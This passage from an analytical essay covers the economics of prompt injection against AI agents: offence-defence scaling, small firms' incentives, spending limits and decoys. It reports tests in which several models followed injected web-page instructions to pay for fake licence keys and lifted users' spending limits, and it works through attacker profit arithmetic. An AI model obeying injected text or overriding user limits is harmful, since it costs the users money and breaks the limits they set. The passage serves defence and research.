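Murphy and Stone start from a model that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. In its simplest form, a system has W weaknesses, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The attacker can then use, on average,

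A × (1 − D/W)

weaknesses. With 100 weaknesses, if each side finds 10, the attacker can use nine. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and it reaches zero when both find them all. Better search tools for everyone therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, with the turning point at half of the weaknesses. An article in War on the Rocks calls this "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

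Early fixes give defenders little protection. A defender who has fixed 10% of the weaknesses may have found far more than any attacker, but an attacker who finds just one still has a 90% chance that it works. Beyond the turning point, each further fix leaves attackers with fewer working weaknesses to find.

If attackers and defenders use similar models, their searches will probably overlap more than the formula assumes. This favours the defender, who fixes any weakness that both sides find. Sprague saw shared blind spots as a reason to hire human hunters, but a blind spot is less dangerous when attackers have it too than when an attacker has different ideas.

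The later, more hopeful part of the model fits prompt injection less well. The model assumes the system stays the same and each fix permanently removes a weakness, but Murphy and Stone point out that new features and even repairs can introduce new weaknesses. Each service an owner connects to an agent also adds places for injections, and adversarial training usually lowers an attack's success rate without reducing it to zero. If weaknesses appear faster than the developer fixes them, more searching may never take the developer past the turning point.

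A defender doesn't have to find every vulnerability, though. Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* objects to the idea that preventing all vulnerabilities is the defender's whole job. Defenders can also isolate parts of a system, make stolen data less useful and catch intruders after they get in. An agent's owner can do all of these. Suppose a filter misses 20% of injections, the model obeys 5% of those, and the user approves 10% of the payments that result. The attack then succeeds 0.1% of the time, the rate in the first example, and halving any one of the three figures would make that attack unprofitable. This works only if the layers fail independently, and a plausible story that fools the model may also fool the user.

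Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives limited support to the claim that cheap attacks favour offence. If the price of finding an attack had been the main obstacle, criminals should at least have copied the methods that researchers gave away. Google's scan had found hardly any sign of this by February 2026. Google's explanation is that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that hijacked systems often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. In the profit condition, V and q were too low for a smaller F to matter much. Google expects attacks to grow now that agents can do more. Many of the cheapest automated attackers also appeared after the scan ended, so their effect may still be to come.

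Automated testing has helped some defenders, since GPT-5.6 resists attacks that regularly worked on earlier models. But the benefit has spread unevenly. In the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-Red, four models in Zscaler's test followed instructions on a web page and paid for a fake licence key. No large losses are known, which could mean that defences are working, that too few agents have access to money, or that victims haven't noticed.

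The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding software vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, and leaves open how they affect the balance between the two. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that deciding which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the aim is to help defenders more either way.

### Small deployers

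Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that defenders invest when attackers do, but Murphy and Stone argue that many companies don't. They use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for these companies, which have old software and few security staff. In the British survey, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the previous year. Such firms tend to spend more only after an attack succeeds.

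According to Murphy and Stone, remaining vulnerable has been a reasonable gamble for companies because conventional hacking needs skilled people, and there are far more vulnerable companies than people to attack them. Fear of prosecution also deters some potential attackers. As AI replaces the skilled labour, it becomes worthwhile to attack firms that previously weren't worth a hacker's time.

The same reasoning applies to a small firm's agents. Suppose a firm has 50 agents, and hijacking one earns the attacker $500. At a success rate of 0.1% and a cost of one cent per target, the attacker earns about $24.50 on average, before the cost of preparing the attack. An attack that costs $2,000 to prepare would lose money, but one that costs $20 makes a small profit, and a program can repeat it on thousands of firms.

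The firm has little reason to respond. It loses an average of $25 per campaign, so a £1,600 day of AI penetration testing would have to stop more than 80 campaigns to pay for itself. Each firm may be right not to buy the test even when together they lose enough to pay for a much better defence.

Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that incentives matter as much as technical design, because different parts of a system belong to people with different interests. The developer of an agent's model, the firm that deploys it and the customer who loses money may be separate parties. The developer can fix a flaw at the lowest cost per agent, but has less reason to pay for the fix if the customer bears the loss. Murphy and Stone make the related point that a company is rarely liable for all the harm a data breach does to the people whose data it loses.

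Small firms benefit from work they couldn't afford themselves. A firm that rents GPT-5.6 gets the results of OpenAI's training as part of the price. It still has to secure its own tools and permissions, but it doesn't need a large laboratory to do that. In Zscaler's second test, giving an agent the address of the real DeBank site protected every model. A firm can also run a published attacker on its own agent. The software often costs little, but someone has to build a safe test copy and understand the results.

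### Making attacks cost more

Each term in the profit condition suggests a way to discourage attackers. The most direct is to limit V, the gain from a hijacked agent. In the first example, a $10 limit on an agent's spending would halve the attacker's gain and leave no profit. The agent must not be able to change this limit. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed users' policies and lifted the users' spending limits. A bank or payment company could enforce the limit instead.

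Companies that control how injections reach agents can reduce N or raise c. The attackers Zscaler found had to manipulate search rankings to get agents to visit their pages. If a search engine removes such pages quickly, the attackers have to pay for new ones, and each page has less time to earn money. Email providers can make it expensive to open the accounts that send injections. Developers could also share the injections they detect, so that an attack caught on one company's agents stops working sooner on others.

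Decoys waste an attacker's effort on worthless targets. If half the agents in the first example were decoys, the attacker's average revenue would fall to one cent per target, exactly the cost of reaching it. A decoy that records the injection would also help developers fix the weakness sooner.

Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, develop this idea for attacks on computer networks. An intruder has reason to continue while

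p × r × V − C > 0,

where p is the chance the intruder sees of reaching something valuable, r is how genuine and useful it seems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of the operation. A good decoy increases C by using up the intruder's time and computing power. Once intruders know that decoys are common, p and r fall on real systems too.

The researchers' decoy would preserve each intruder's changes, so someone who installs a program and comes back a week later would find it still there. A system that reset itself would reveal that it is a decoy. The researchers propose to judge such a system by how much effort attackers put into it for each unit of resources the defender uses.

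So far they have measured only the defender's half of that ratio, not how much of an attacker's time or money the decoy wastes. Their prototype imitates a server that people log in to remotely. It uses ordinary software for routine responses and a language model for the rest. Together with shorter prompts, this cut the cost of each session by about 63% compared with using the model for everything. The version they tested does not yet remember intruders. Nobody has shown that the approach would work for prompt injections, where the decoy would have to pass for an agent with something worth stealing.

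Cantelli-Forti and colleagues expect decoys to work best against automated attacks on many low-value targets, where a small extra cost can remove the profit. Decoys are much less useful against an attacker seeking a large payout. At a success rate of 0.1%, an $88,000 invoice is worth $88 on average to the attacker for every agent that reads it, and still $44 if half of those agents are decoys. A company worried about that attack would do better to require a person to approve any new supplier's invoice after checking it with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the email.
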